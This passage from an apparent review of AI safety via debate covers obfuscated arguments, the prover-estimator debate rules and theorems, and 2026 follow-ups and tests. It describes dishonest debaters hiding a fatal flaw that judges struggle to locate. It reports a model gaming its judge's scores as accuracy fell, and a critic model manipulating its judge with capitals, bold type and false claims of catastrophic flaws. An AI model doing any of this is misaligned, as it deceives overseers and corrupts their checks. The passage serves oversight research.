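Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA argument itself would cause trouble, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not work out the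 answer themselves.

Dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim, because they couldn't tell which half of the argument contained it even at the first split. Honest arguments were also long, and two of them had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any single claim was between probabilities of roughly 100 and 96 per cent, so a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side.

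These debates were exploratory. Barnes and Christiano do not report how often the tactic worked, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. The debates are good evidence that people can build such arguments, but not that a model would do so in ordinary training.

An earlier problem, in which debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, had a more successful solution. The author who kept redefining "goals" in the safety argument did the same thing. Barnes and Christiano's solution is to save a copy of a model when it makes a statement, so that its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose a convenient meaning.

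Leike's answer to obfuscated arguments is to reject work that comes without evidence people can evaluate. If a model writes code that relies on a number being prime but can't show that the number is prime, the evaluator rejects the code, even if the model is right. This prevents evaluators from accepting some bad work, but it also makes them reject some useful work. It helps less with an obfuscated argument, which contains plenty of evidence and one bad claim somewhere in it.

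### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the false claim. A round works as follows:

1. The *prover* breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* states how likely these are to be true.
3. The prover picks one whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
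4. The debate continues with that claim. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that is left.

The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if the prover correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low, and loses points if the prover was wrong. There is no human verdict before the last round, so until then the estimator's probability for a claim is compared with the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims.

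Suppose the prover splits a false conclusion into ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion a probability of 0. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one claim is false. If the prover picks a claim and challenges 0.9 as too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when the claim is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Challenging 0.9 as too high also has an average gain of 0, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that it can't locate.

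If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, the same estimates give it a reliable gain of 0.1. But if the argument needs 1,000 claims to all be true, a dishonest estimator can deny the true conclusion while giving each claim a probability of 0.999, and the prover gains only 0.001 for exposing this.

The theorem therefore requires a *stability* assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the errors all occur together. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of the studies support it, ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all *q* claims to be true, ρ is *q*.

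With *d* rounds of debate, the theorem guarantees two things:

- **An honest prover can win.** If the prover can answer every question that comes up and has a stable way to break down the problem, it can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **A dishonest prover does worse on average.** For any prover, some estimator can limit its average score to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error term. The estimator needs only a limited amount of computing relative to the prover's.

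With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/256. A prover that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly can be limited to about 0.6/256, so training should favour correct answers. The protection against dishonest provers doesn't require arguments to be stable. If a true conclusion has only unstable arguments, the prover may lose, so the rules reject some correct work to avoid accepting bad work.

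The guarantee applies only to the average over many questions, so any single verdict can be wrong. It also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct, so it doesn't protect against people who share a mistaken view about alignment. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, which is about a billion for ten claims per round. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the procedure in the proof requires the correct answers in advance.

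### Extensions and tests in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents simpler rules for the same class of stable problems. One model, Alice, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. Another, Bob, either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a smaller claim to examine. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, which needs a majority of 50. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of them at random. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob can win by pointing this out.

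The new guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for either debater, whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Bob has to repeat the debate roughly ρ^*d* times to be confident of catching a lie. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, he needs on the order of 64 debates, compared with the 970,299 claims (99³) in the full argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Handling less stable arguments would require knowing more about how people judge.

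All these results describe what debaters should do, but training may not produce models that do it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that debate research should focus on what models can learn as well as which answers a judge can certify.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they describe as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The estimator's accuracy on reading-comprehension questions about long passages stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the smaller claims were barely related to the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But their models were very small by current standards, with one to eight billion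 parameters, and the debates were short. They also did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules protect against obfuscation.

Simpler debates have worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with another language model as judge. Without a critic, the model's scores kept rising even after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. When a critic attacked each solution, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers.

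The critic also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in capitals and bold type and claiming that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in early runs, so the researchers limited the length of the critiques. This limit might also have kept the critic from explaining some real errors.

Debate also seems to help judges when nobody is training the debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, human and model judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate had an advantage over a single adviser in code, logic and mathematics, but only for judges above a certain level of ability.

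### What mathematics adds

Evidence from mathematics supports the claim that people can confirm a reported flaw quickly, as Castillo-Ramirez did with AI-generated counterexamples. But olympiad judges missed errors and IMProofBench's graders disagreed with each other, which suggests that mathematicians are less reliable when they have to find the flaw themselves. These judges and graders worked in a field with fixed definitions, so reviewers of alignment arguments are unlikely to do much better without help.

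Wentworth's point about selection applies here too. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and formal proofs are the clearest example of a problem in NP. Both sides would therefore expect Lean to succeed with the Riemann hypothesis, so its success is weak evidence about checking arguments that nobody can state formally.

Lean also handles obfuscation in a way that debate can't, because its kernel checks every inference and no debater has to guess where the flaw is. Proofs are poorly suited to prover-estimator debate because they usually need all their steps, which makes them unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for the others. In alignment, debate would then cover claims such as "the tests resemble deployment", but nobody knows how many alignment arguments have a stable form.

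An early version of the prover-estimator debate paper also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and repaired it. The acknowledgements also thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. People could find and fix the mistake because this part of the case for debate is mathematics, but no proof can show that human judges will be right about the last claim in a debate.

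A counterexample such as *x*ⁿ also lets a mathematician reject a proof without finding the bad line. In an alignment debate, the honest side's reason for doubt is often another informal argument, which the judge also has to assess.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton chose competition mathematics because they had the correct answers and could measure accuracy separately from the judge's scores. This showed them that the model trained without a critic was getting worse while its scores improved. On alignment questions that have no answer key, developers would see only the improving scores.
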